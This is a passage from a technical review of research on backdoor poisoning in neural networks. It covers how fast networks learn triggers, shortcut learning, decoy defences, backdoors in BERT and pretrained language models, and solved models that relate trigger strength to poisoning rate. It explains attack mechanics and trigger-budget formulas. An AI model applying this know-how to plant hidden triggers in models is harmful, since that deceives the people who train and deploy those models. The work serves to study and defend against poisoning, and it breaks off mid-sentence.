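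Their defence repeatedly selects the examples with the lowest loss and trains the network again on those alone. It treats these examples as the most trustworthy, whereas the method of Li and colleagues treats them as suspect. Both papers report success against backdoors.

The amount of poison is a more likely reason for the different results than the type of attack. Shen and Sanghavi used 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, while the nine-attack experiment used 5,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Shen and Sanghavi tested only simple BadNets attacks, but BadNets was among the attacks learned fastest in Li and colleagues' own experiment. Shen and Sanghavi also measured accuracy instead of loss, but that alone would hardly reverse the order.

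*BackdoorBench* reports more exceptions. In some BadNets runs, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the attack success rate was high by the end. The paper attributes this to data augmentation interfering with the small patch. Li and colleagues had trained without augmentation. They also found that four of six attacks succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the rate at which Shen and Sanghavi saw clean images learned first. A backdoor can therefore work very well without being learned first, which weakens the argument that it must be learned fast to succeed.

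An attacker might also try to slow the learning on purpose. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attack that kept the loss on poisoned images high could get past their threshold, but in 2021 they knew of no way to design one without control over the training procedure.

### A race between the trigger and the features

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) worked out when a network should learn the trigger first. They studied a simplified convolutional network on a two-class task. The network applies the same filters to every patch of an image, and one patch in each image contains one of $K$ equally common useful features. In a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images, the attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger and changes the label.

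Let $a$ be the overlap between one of the network's filters and the trigger. It starts out very small, at about $\sigma_0\lVert v\rVert$, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the strength of the trigger. With the activation function that Li and Liu chose, the overlap grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Leaving out constants and the learning rate,

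$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx \varepsilon \lVert v\rVert^2 a^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{a(t)} \approx \frac{1}{a(0)} - \varepsilon\lVert v\rVert^2 t$$

The overlap becomes large when the right-hand side approaches zero, which gives the time needed to learn the trigger. The same calculation applies to an ordinary feature of strength $\lVert u\rVert$, except that each feature appears in only one image out of $K$:

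$$T_{\text{trigger}} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\sigma_0\lVert v\rVert^3}, \qquad T_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{K}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_0\lVert u\rVert^3}$$

Dividing one by the other shows who wins the race:

$$\frac{T_{\text{feature}}}{T_{\text{trigger}}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon K}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)^3$$

Suppose there are 100 features and the trigger is as strong as each of them. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the network learns the trigger about 11 times as fast as the features. At 1%, it learns both at about the same time, and at 0.1%, the trigger takes ten times as long as the features. Making the trigger a little more than twice as strong would offset the delay at 0.1%, because learning speed grows with the cube of the trigger's strength. Frequency and strength can therefore substitute for each other, and the theory allows for both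 Li and colleagues' result and Shen and Sanghavi's earlier one.

The theory also explains why the trigger still overrides the ordinary features after the network has learned both. A dirty-label image contains an ordinary feature that indicates one class and a trigger that indicates the other. The network can fit the attacker's label only if the trigger influences the output more than the feature. Li and Liu prove that the trigger keeps this advantage late in training, while accuracy on clean images remains high.

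These results depend on the strong assumptions that the trigger has nothing in common with any useful feature and that poisoned images are a small minority. The main theorem also covers only cases in which the trigger is common or strong enough to be learned first. The cube comes from the chosen activation function, so the power may differ in other networks.

Li and Liu also tested the theory on real images. With BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first five epochs, and the poisoned images had larger gradients. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the attack success rate took 18 epochs to stay above 95% at a poisoning rate of 2%, 11 epochs at 5% and 9 at 10%. At 1%, it never reached that level and ended at 79%. Higher poisoning rates sped up learning, as the theory predicts, but the effect was smaller. If learning time were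 inversely proportional to the poisoning rate, raising the rate from 2% to 10% would have cut it from 18 epochs to fewer than four.

### Four phases of training

Loss curves show how well a network fits its examples but not what happens inside it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, examined the last hidden layer of image classifiers during 120 epochs of training. Their main measure was the mutual information between the input $X$ and the layer's activations $T$:

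$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The mutual information between the input image and the activations is zero if the activations reveal nothing about which image went in, and high if they distinguish individual images well. In an ordinary network, measuring it is of little use, because even tiny differences in activation can identify an image. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the activations during training and estimated the mutual information with a second neural network. In a test where the true value was known to be 0.1936, their method gave 0.1929.

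The researchers divide training into early learning, a transition around the peak of the mutual information, a compression phase in which the network discards unneeded detail, and final convergence. At a poisoning rate of 10%, BadNets images formed a separate cluster during early learning. The cluster later split into smaller groups, which they interpret as the network learning the trigger first and the images' original content afterwards. Images from the Blend attack also separated early, but their mutual information fell almost to zero as the layer kept the trigger and lost nearly everything else about the picture.

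Poisoned images from WaNet, however, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding a visible pattern, stayed mixed with clean ones during early learning and separated only in the compression and convergence phases. This suggests that subtle triggers can take longer to learn even when they are as common as a whole class. The evidence is indirect because Liu and colleagues observed the clusters in two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can distort distances, and did not compare the loss on poisoned and clean images.

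Liu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate to 1%. For BadNets, the hidden layer then contained less information about the network's predictions on poisoned images. They take this as a sign that the network found it harder to link such varied images to the target class when it had fewer of them. For Blend and WaNet, the layer quickly lost almost all information about the individual poisoned images. The differences between attacks at a 10% poisoning rate therefore change at lower rates.

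### The order in language models

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, found the same early learning in BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were rare letter combinations in one experiment and a short sentence in another. They explained the speed with Fourier analysis, which splits a function into a low-frequency part that varies slowly and a high-frequency part that varies rapidly. Neural networks tend to fit the low-frequency part first. The network's output on poisoned reviews was almost entirely low-frequency, and its high-frequency part was typically about 100 times smaller than on clean reviews. After some initial fluctuation, the error on the low-frequency part also fell faster for poisoned reviews.

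Part of this result follows from Wu and colleagues' choice to measure poisoned and clean reviews separately. All poisoned reviews have the same label, so the correct output on them is constant and has no high-frequency part. Detecting the trigger is harder, because one added word has to reverse the classification of an otherwise unchanged review. The separate measurements leave out this sharp difference between poisoned and clean reviews.

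The researchers also built a defence that rescales the frequencies to help the model learn the clean task sooner. It reduced the average attack success rate to below 15% on several datasets and worked with larger models, including Llama 2. This fits their explanation, but the rescaling may not account for the whole effect, because the defence also limits how much of the model can change and uses a few dozen clean examples to steer its updates.

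When pretraining data contains very little poison, however, a model can learn a backdoor late in training and still need very few examples of it. In the runs by Souly and colleagues with 250 poisoned documents, the two smaller models had processed about 9 billion and 18 billion tokens of almost entirely clean text before the backdoor began to appear.

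## Shortcut experiments: which features networks prefer

A trigger's frequency and strength partly explain how early a network learns it, but not why the network uses it at all when it could fit the poisoned images in other ways. Research on shortcut learning offers one explanation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, one network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had instead learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

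Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network could have used shape, size or position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects swapped corners. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the right feature, so the choice of position must have come from the network and the way it learns.

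### Colour before orientation

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the label equally well. For instance, every object in one class might be red, small, triangular and upright. They then tested the networks on images where the four cues disagreed, to see which cue the networks followed. With three classes, if a network relies only on colour, its predictions match the colour cue every time and each of the other cues a third of the time.

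The researchers trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), each from ten random starting points. All three relied mainly on colour. The convolutional network also used size somewhat, shape less, and orientation least. When colour no longer indicated the label, size took its place.

To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is. They looked for the smallest convolutional network that could fit labels based on one cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. They connect this with earlier theoretical work on networks with random parameters. If $K(f)$ is the complexity of a function $f$, the probability that random parameters produce $f$ has an upper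 limit of roughly

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $a$ is positive. The limit shrinks exponentially as complexity grows, so simple functions can occupy much more of the space of possible parameters. Training is then more likely to end at one of them. In line with this, when the researchers started training some distance away from an orientation-based solution, the network tended to switch to colour. Networks that started near a colour-based solution stayed with it.

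The explanation is partly circular, because the researchers measured complexity with the same kind of network whose preferences they wanted to explain. "Simple" here means easy for that network, and the number of parameters measures that only roughly.

### One altered pixel

A shortcut can cover much less of an image than an object's colour does. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image and left the labels correct. Each class had its own pixel position and colour. The researchers searched for the pair that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images of that class.

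A standard network (ResNet-18) trained on these images reached almost 100% training accuracy but classified only 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. The altered images were still usable, since a network trained on the original images classified 99.52% of them correctly. When Wu and colleagues moved the pixel changes to other images at random, the network trained on altered images predicted the label paired with the pixel 72.43% of the time. Increasing the size of another network from 0.37 million to 146 million parameters did not help, and its test accuracy stayed between about 15% and 22%.

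The pixel worked best when it was always the same:

| Change to each training image | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.01% |
| Position and colour from the search | 15.56% |
| Position from the search, random colour | 46.22% |
| Random position and colour, fixed for each class | 50.67% on average |
| Fixed colour, varying position | 85.34% |

Random disturbances during training also weakened the shortcut. With Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 61.68%. A network apparently ignores the image's content only if the pixel is a reliable enough substitute.

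### Predictivity and availability

Scimeca and colleagues compared cues that indicated the label equally well, but most real features differ in reliability too. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated artificial data with a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$, and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

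$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and the amplification factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how available each feature is. In one series of experiments, the core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut alone 85%, but the shortcut's amplification was 64 times as high. The networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

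Linear models showed hardly any such bias, but it appeared once the model had a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted inputs. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Hermann and colleagues derived the same contrast mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to changes in the availability of both features. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how far apart the two classes are on that feature. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.28$, and 85% to $\mu \approx 1.04$. The ReLU network therefore becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's amplification $\alpha$ is more than about 1.24 times the other's.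 The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, but not its size in a real network.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the success of small triggers. They trained ResNet-18 on images that contained a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger object, even when the smaller one's colour predicted the label more reliably. Yet in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, networks learned a single altered pixel instead of the content of the photographs. The two results are compatible if area is only one of the things that make a feature available. The circle and square appeared at random positions and their colours were not perfectly reliable, whereas the altered pixel had an extreme colour, stayed in a fixed position and always indicated the correct label.

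If the bias comes from the activation function, a different function should change the preference. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this on images that combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10. Either half was enough to predict the label. A small ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when the digit was uninformative. The researchers then searched for activation functions that would favour a chosen half, repeatedly training a new network, measuring its accuracy on images where only that half was informative, and adjusting the function. One resulting function moved the preference towards the photographs and another towards the digits.

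This is evidence that gradient descent does not inevitably produce simplicity bias. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on informative photographs alone, and with long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple features.

### From every image to one in a hundred

In all these experiments, the shortcut was useful for most or all of the training images, whereas a backdoor trigger may appear in fewer than 1%. In the red-square attack on CIFAR-10, the square predicts the labels of the whole training set much less accurately than the images' content does. A classifier that looked only at the square would get the 500 poisoned images right and guess on the rest, for a training accuracy of about 11%. A classifier that recognized every object and ignored the square would be wrong on only about 450 images, for an accuracy of 99.1%.

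A network can, however, learn both the square and the features of the objects. The square is little help overall, but it always predicts the label when it appears, so it lets the network fit the poisoned images, whose labels don't match their objects. This is why a backdoor preserves clean accuracy while the one-pixel shortcut destroys it. Wu and colleagues gave the network a way to classify every image without using the object, whereas the backdoor attacker leaves 99% of the images without any shortcut. Turner and colleagues' experiment falls in between, because they poisoned an entire class and the network stopped recognizing that class without the trigger.

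A network can fail to learn even a simple trigger if the trigger is rare in the training data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, fine-tuned three vision transformers on ImageNet with a BadNets attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded about 97% to 98% of the time in all three. At 1%, it succeeded 97.02% of the time in the largest model but less than 0.2% of the time in the two smaller ones. The type of attack was the same, so the trigger's simplicity cannot explain the difference.

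### What relabelling changes

Mislabelling an image gives the trigger an advantage that ordinary shortcuts lack. The image's content fits a different label, so the trigger is the only feature that consistently predicts the attacker's label. On a correctly labelled image, the content also predicts the label, so the network can rely on it instead of the trigger.

A model with two classes shows how much this matters. Suppose that the image's content contributes $c$ to the score of its true class, and the trigger contributes $t$ to the score of the attacker's class. With $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the probability of the training label is

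$$p_{\text{correct label}} = \sigma(c+t), \qquad p_{\text{changed label}} = \sigma(t-c)$$

Training pushes $t$ upwards with a force of $1-p$. If the network already recognizes the objects well ($c = 3$) but has not yet learned the trigger, this force is 0.05 for the correctly labelled image and 0.95 for the mislabelled one.

With correct labels, $t = 1$ is enough to give the training label a probability of 98%. When the attacker adds that trigger to an image of the other class, the attacker's label gets a probability of only $\sigma(1-3)$, or 12%. With changed labels, reaching 98% in training requires $t \approx 7$, which easily outweighs the content of a new image. The relabelled examples therefore train the network to follow the trigger when it conflicts with the image content, which is what the attacker wants.

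The results for clean-label attacks fit this account. Zhu and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10. When they poisoned 10% of the target class, or 500 images, SIG succeeded 48.18% of the time and the Turner attack only 1.78%. When they poisoned half of the class, the rates were 70.50% and 95.44%. The number of poisoned images needed varies greatly with the details of the attack, and Turner and colleagues had often succeeded with 75 distorted images. In this model, distorting an image lowers $c$.

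This limits what simplicity bias can explain. The experiments on equally valid cues resemble clean-label poisoning, where the trigger and the object both predict the label. Networks often do not rely on the trigger there, even though a small fixed pattern is the simpler cue, perhaps because the object predicts the label in all 5,000 images of the class and the trigger in only a few hundred. Dirty-label attacks work better. They only require the network to learn one rule for many mislabeled images more easily than it memorizes each image, not to prefer the trigger to the object.

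### Triggers that are not simple

Networks also learn triggers that are far more complicated than a coloured square, such as the slight warp of WaNet and the varying patterns of Dynamic. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, with a poisoning rate of 10% and no defence, WaNet succeeded 92.27% of the time and Dynamic 85.03%, compared with 99.93% for BadNets. Both attacks also add mismatched triggers to other training images and leave their labels correct, so the network has to learn which warps or patterns indicate the attacker's label and cannot simply detect that one is present.

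These attacks rule out the strongest version of the simplicity explanation, that a network learns a trigger only because it is among the simplest features in the data. A weaker version is still possible, in which the trigger only has to be simpler than memorizing the poisoned images one by one. A warp is complicated to describe, but with 5,000 poisoned images, one rule that detects it may still be much simpler than thousands of memorized exceptions. This difference should shrink as the number of poisoned images falls, so complex triggers should need more of them than simple ones.

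A feature that looks complicated to a person may also be easy for a network to learn. A warp changes edges all over the image, so it could be highly available to the network even though people hardly notice it. Complexity needs to be measured independently of what the network learns. Otherwise, "simple" can come to mean whatever the network learned, and the claim that networks prefer simple features becomes impossible to refute.

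### A decoy for the trigger

Zhu and colleagues came closer to such a measure by testing whether a shallow path learns a trigger before a deep one does, as it should if the trigger is simple. They took the 16-layer WideResNet from the loss-curve experiments and added a two-layer branch that ran from the input directly to the final classifier. They averaged the two branches' predictions to get the network's prediction, and tracked both branches through the first five epochs of training under five attacks.

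In this period, the shallow branch had the higher attack success rate and the deep branch had the higher clean accuracy. In a test with eight attacks, the researchers also compared the gradients at each branch's outputs, which measure how strongly training pushes on those outputs. The gradients were equal at the start. Within six epochs, the shallow branch's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times the deep branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times for SIG and another clean-label attack. On clean images, the ratio stayed close to 1.

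Zhu and colleagues conclude that the shallow branch fits the poisoned images and leaves the deep one with almost no gradient from which to learn the trigger. The mathematics of averaging shows how this can happen. If the deep branch gives the training label a probability of $p$ and the shallow branch gives it $q$, the gradients with respect to their scores for that label have magnitudes of

$$g_{\text{deep}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p+q}, \qquad g_{\text{shallow}} = \frac{q(1-q)}{p+q}$$

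With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.004$, the shallow branch's gradient is about 23 times as large as the deep branch's. The ratio is the same with $p = 0.996$, when the deep branch has already fitted the image. The first case is more likely for BadNets, since the deep branch tended to group poisoned images with their true classes. In the clean-label attacks, the deep branch could have recognized the objects, so the ratios above 1,000 are weaker evidence that it was deprived of training signal.

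The separation is also temporary, as Zhu and colleagues report that the deep branch eventually learns the trigger. Even if the shallow branch is certain of the attacker's label, the average probability is only 50% while the deep branch gives that label no probability. The loss is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the deep branch can still lower it by learning the trigger.

To keep the branches apart, the researchers used the shallow one as a decoy. After the first epoch, they add four loss terms that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions, and the weight of each branch varies from image to image. They remove the decoy after training. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the remaining network's mean attack success rate was 0.48% with all four terms and 90.79% with none of them. On unpoisoned training data, the method lowered accuracy from 91.19% to 90.37%.

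The low success rates therefore depend on training terms designed to separate the branches, and only the first few epochs show what the branches learn without them. The decoy also has an attention mechanism that highlights small, informative regions of the image, which might favour a patch. This mechanism does not seem essential for simple triggers, because the defence still reduced BadNets' success rate to zero without it.

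A decoy with one, two or three layers worked against BadNets, but only the two-layer version with attention worked against the more complex WaNet and Dynamic triggers. With a one-layer decoy, these two attacks still succeeded 81.71% and 86.34% of the time, respectively, which suggests that their triggers are harder for a shallow network to learn. The three-layer decoy learned the Dynamic trigger quickly but failed because its confident predictions caused the weighting rule to send the poisoned images back to the main network. Zhu and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 1%, so it is unclear whether a shallow branch would also be the first to learn a trigger that appears in only a few dozen images.

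## Two exactly solved models: trigger strength against number of poisons

In Li and Liu's theory of learning speed, a stronger trigger can make up for a lower poisoning rate. Two papers from 2026 calculate how well a backdoor works after training, using models simple enough to solve exactly. Seddik and Seddik derive how strong a trigger must be when a given share of the data is poisoned. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues find in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that a trigger can also be too strong during training.

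### Frozen features and learned features

In the lazy regime, a network's parameters move so little during training that its internal features stay almost fixed. The output then changes nearly linearly as the parameters move away from their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Training a network in the lazy regime amounts to fitting a linear model to fixed features, the gradients $\phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$. The neural tangent kernel, $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, measures how much training on one input affects the output on another. In the feature-learning regime, the features adapt to the data. Modern networks generally train in the feature-learning regime, but the lazy regime is much easier to analyse.

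In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) used the lazy approximation to design poisoned images. They trained an image classifier with about 10 million parameters to tell trucks from deer, with faint vertical stripes as the trigger. When they added the stripes to randomly chosen trucks and labelled them "deer", 30 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 49.6%, and 300 gave 89.3%. Using 30 images optimized against the kernel gave a success rate of 90.7%.

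Their analysis of a single poisoned image shows where the extra power comes from. Let $\phi_\perp(x)$ be the part of an input's features that no combination of clean training examples can reproduce. Adding a poisoned image $x_p$ with label $y_p$ changes the output on a triggered test image $x_a$ by

$$\frac{\phi_\perp(x_p)\cdot\phi_\perp(x_a)}{\lVert\phi_\perp(x_p)\rVert^2}\,\bigl(y_p - f(x_p)\bigr)$$

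where $f(x_p)$ is the output before poisoning. Suppose that only the trigger contributes to $\phi_\perp$, with strength $a$ in training and $b$ in the test. The fraction then equals $b/a$, so a fainter training trigger produces a larger response to the same test trigger. The model has to fit the poisoned label exactly, and it can only do that with a faint trigger by giving the trigger a large weight. In line with this, the optimization generally made the stripes fainter, and more so when there were fewer poisoned images.

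The lazy approximation worked only with features from a network that had already trained on clean images. Ten images designed with the kernel from that network succeeded 72.1% of the time. The rate fell to 11.3% when Hayase and Oh computed the kernel from random starting weights, and to 23.1% for an infinitely wide network, where the lazy approximation is exact. The latter is about the same as the 21.3% achieved with ten randomly chosen images of trucks with stripes. Even the best kernel overestimated the success of very small attacks. One designed image gave 85.2% success in the kernel model but 11.0% in the real network.

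A model with frozen features can still be vulnerable. Hayase and Oh also attacked a model with a Laplace kernel, in which the influence of one example on another falls off quickly with distance. With ten poisoned images, the attack succeeded only 11% of the time, even on the training data, while a single poisoned image was enough for 100% success with the neural tangent kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases. They attribute the difference to distant examples influencing each other more in the neural tangent kernel.

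### Three clouds of points

Seddik and Seddik replace images with two clouds of random points. Points labelled $+1$ are centred on $\mu$ and points labelled $-1$ on $-\mu$. Both clouds have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the points vary in each direction. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the $+1$ points, moves each by $\alpha v$, and relabels them $-1$. Here $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ is its strength. Since half of all points originally belong to the $+1$ class, the poisoning rate is $\pi/2$.

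The results depend mainly on two distances, both measured relative to the random variation within a class:

$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}, \qquad A = \alpha T \quad\text{with}\quad T = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

$S$ measures how well separated the classes are. The best possible clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so $S = 2$ gives 97.7%. $A$ is the trigger's strength in standard deviations. The main results assume the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so it has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

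The lazy model in this comparison is a linear classifier, $f(x) = w\cdot x + c$, which assigns an input to the class given by the sign of $f(x)$. Training minimizes the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label. If poisoned points are rare, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger direction is approximately

$$w_v \approx -\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,\pi A$$

A triggered test point lies a distance $A$ along the same direction, so the trigger lowers its score by an amount proportional to $\pi A^2$. The effect levels off once the classifier fits the poisoned points well. When $\pi$ is small and $A$ large, the attack success rate is

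$$\text{attack success rate} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right), \qquad e = \pi A^2$$

For $S = 2$ and a success rate of 90%, the expression in brackets must equal 1.28. This requires $e/(e+2) = 0.73$, or $e \approx 5.4$. If the attacker poisons 1% of the $+1$ class, the trigger strength must be $A = \sqrt{5.4/0.01} \approx 23$, so the trigger has to move a point by 23 standard deviations, which is very conspicuous.

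### A squared feature

The feature-learning model adds one nonlinear term:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

Here $u$ is the direction of a feature and $\beta$ the weight of its square. Seddik and Seddik choose the $u$ that responds most strongly to the trigger. For a triggered point, $u\cdot x$ is then about $A$ and its square about $A^2$. The argument for the linear model applies again with $A^2$ in place of $A$. The weight $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi A^2$, and the trigger changes the score by an amount proportional to $\pi A^4$. In the limit of very rare poison, the success rate becomes

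$$\text{attack success rate} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{q}{q+4}\right), \qquad q = \pi A^4$$

Seddik and Seddik define the budget curve as the smallest strength that reaches a chosen success rate, as a function of $\pi$. Keeping $\pi A^2$ constant in the linear model requires a strength proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, while keeping $\pi A^4$ constant in the quadratic model requires one proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the quadratic one.

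The quarter-power law applies when poison is extremely rare and is less accurate at common poisoning rates. The table continues the example with $S = 2$ and 90% success. The last column uses the paper's exact formulas for the trained weights, which also include the random variation along the trigger direction.

| Poisoned share of the $+1$ class | Linear model | Quadratic model, limiting formula | Quadratic model, exact weights |
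|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 232 | 18 | 19 |

In the exact quadratic model, the hundredfold reduction therefore requires a trigger only about 2.5 times as strong. At 1%, the limiting formula overstates the quadratic model's advantage, but that model still needs a trigger only about a third as strong as the linear model does.

Both models also reproduce the small effect of backdoors on clean accuracy. To first order in $\pi$, the poison slightly raises accuracy on one class and lowers it equally on the other, so mean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. Attack success has the same upper limit in both models, $\Phi((1+S^2)/S)$ when poison is rare. For $S = 2$, this limit is 99.4%, however strong the trigger.

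### How much of this is feature learning?

In the main analysis, Seddik and Seddik set the direction $u$ by hand. They tested this choice by training $u$ along with the other parameters, with $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 10\%$. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at a trigger strength of $A = 4$ and 64% at $A = 16$. The attack success rate was within 0.03 of the best that any direction could give.

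The squared feature has a larger effect than the linear weights once its overlap with the trigger exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, which is 32% for $\pi = 1\%$ and 10% for $\pi = 0.01\%$. A randomly chosen direction would rarely overlap this much. Its typical overlap is about 2% in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

A lazy network has many frozen neurons, however, and with enough of them and enough data, it could combine their random squared features into a detector for the trigger. The better exponent comes from a squared feature along the trigger direction, and adapting to the data is one efficient way to get that feature. The linear classifier therefore represents only the simplest kind of lazy model, and the kernel experiments of Hayase and Oh show that nonlinear ones can be very vulnerable.

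Seddik and Seddik also tested their formulas on pairs of classes from three image collections: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. They measured the mean and covariance of the images and drew 10,000 new points from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances. Because these points are Gaussian by construction, the tests show that the formulas hold for finite samples with realistic covariances, but not that they hold for the images themselves. The fitted exponents were close to $-1/4$ for the quadratic model and $-1/2$ for the linear one as the poisoned share of the class varied from 1% to 36%.

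The reported success rates are harder to interpret. For the digits, with $\pi = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 1$, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic feature and 15% without it. Clean accuracy was also higher with the feature, at 97% compared with 85%, although the theory predicts equal clean accuracy when poison is rare. The gap in attack success is also larger than the formulas predict. The linear model's results at several strengths suggest that $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to about two or three standard deviations, and at that strength the quadratic model should succeed at most about a third of the time. Part of the difference must therefore come from something other than the predicted trigger detector.

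A separate experiment trained the same neural network in the lazy and feature-learning regimes. The feature-learning version needed a weaker trigger at every fraction of poisoned data tested, on artificial data and all three image datasets. This supports the direction of the effect outside the one-neuron model, but not necessarily the exponent.

### When a stronger training trigger backfires

In the Seddik model, the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time. In the physical world, an attacker may be able to choose the strength freely only in training. For example, the size of a sticker on a real stop sign is limited, but the attacker can draw a sticker of any size on the training images. Flynn and colleagues therefore fix the test strength and vary only the training strength.

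Their data are also two Gaussian clouds, with a share of one class shifted and relabelled. They study linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, including logistic regression, the standard linear method for estimating class probabilities. They let the number of input dimensions grow in proportion to the number of examples, so chance patterns in the training set still affect the result, whereas Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited training data.

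For squared loss, and for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the average weight on the trigger direction has the form

$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{a\alpha}{b + c\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the training strength and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty. This weight rises at first, reaches its highest value at $\alpha = \sqrt{b/c}$, and then falls towards zero. A very faint trigger gives the classifier little to learn from. With a very strong one, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and the classifier has no reason to increase it further. For logistic regression, Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight also peaks at a finite strength and eventually falls at least as fast as $\log(\alpha)/\alpha$.

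The attack success rate for a fixed test strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $h_\mu$ measures how strongly the classifier relies on the real difference between the classes, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its output. As the training trigger gets stronger, $h_v$ eventually falls and $h_\mu$ rises, so the attack becomes less effective.

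Clean accuracy also rises as the trigger gets stronger. Poisoned examples with a faint trigger are nearly ordinary examples with wrong labels, so they interfere with learning the real task. A strong trigger moves them away from the clean data, so the classifier can fit them separately. In the theory, this rise depends on chance patterns in a limited training set. For CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 input dimensions and about 9,600 training images, such patterns account for about a fifth of the variance in the classifier's output in the theory.

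Flynn and colleagues compared these predictions with logistic regression and ResNet-18 on the same pictures. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the top left corner. At the test strength of 0.5, it raised each colour value in the patch by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied the training strength from 0 to 1.5 and kept the poisoning rate at 5%. As the training strength increased, the attack success rate of both models, averaged over 25 runs, rose to a peak and then fell, while clean accuracy increased. The ResNet-18 result is important because the theory covers only linear classifiers, but the result comes from a single two-class task.

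### The same formula with two different test triggers

The two papers agree once the training and test strengths are separate. When poison is rare, the weight on the trigger in the linear model of Seddik and Seddik is proportional to

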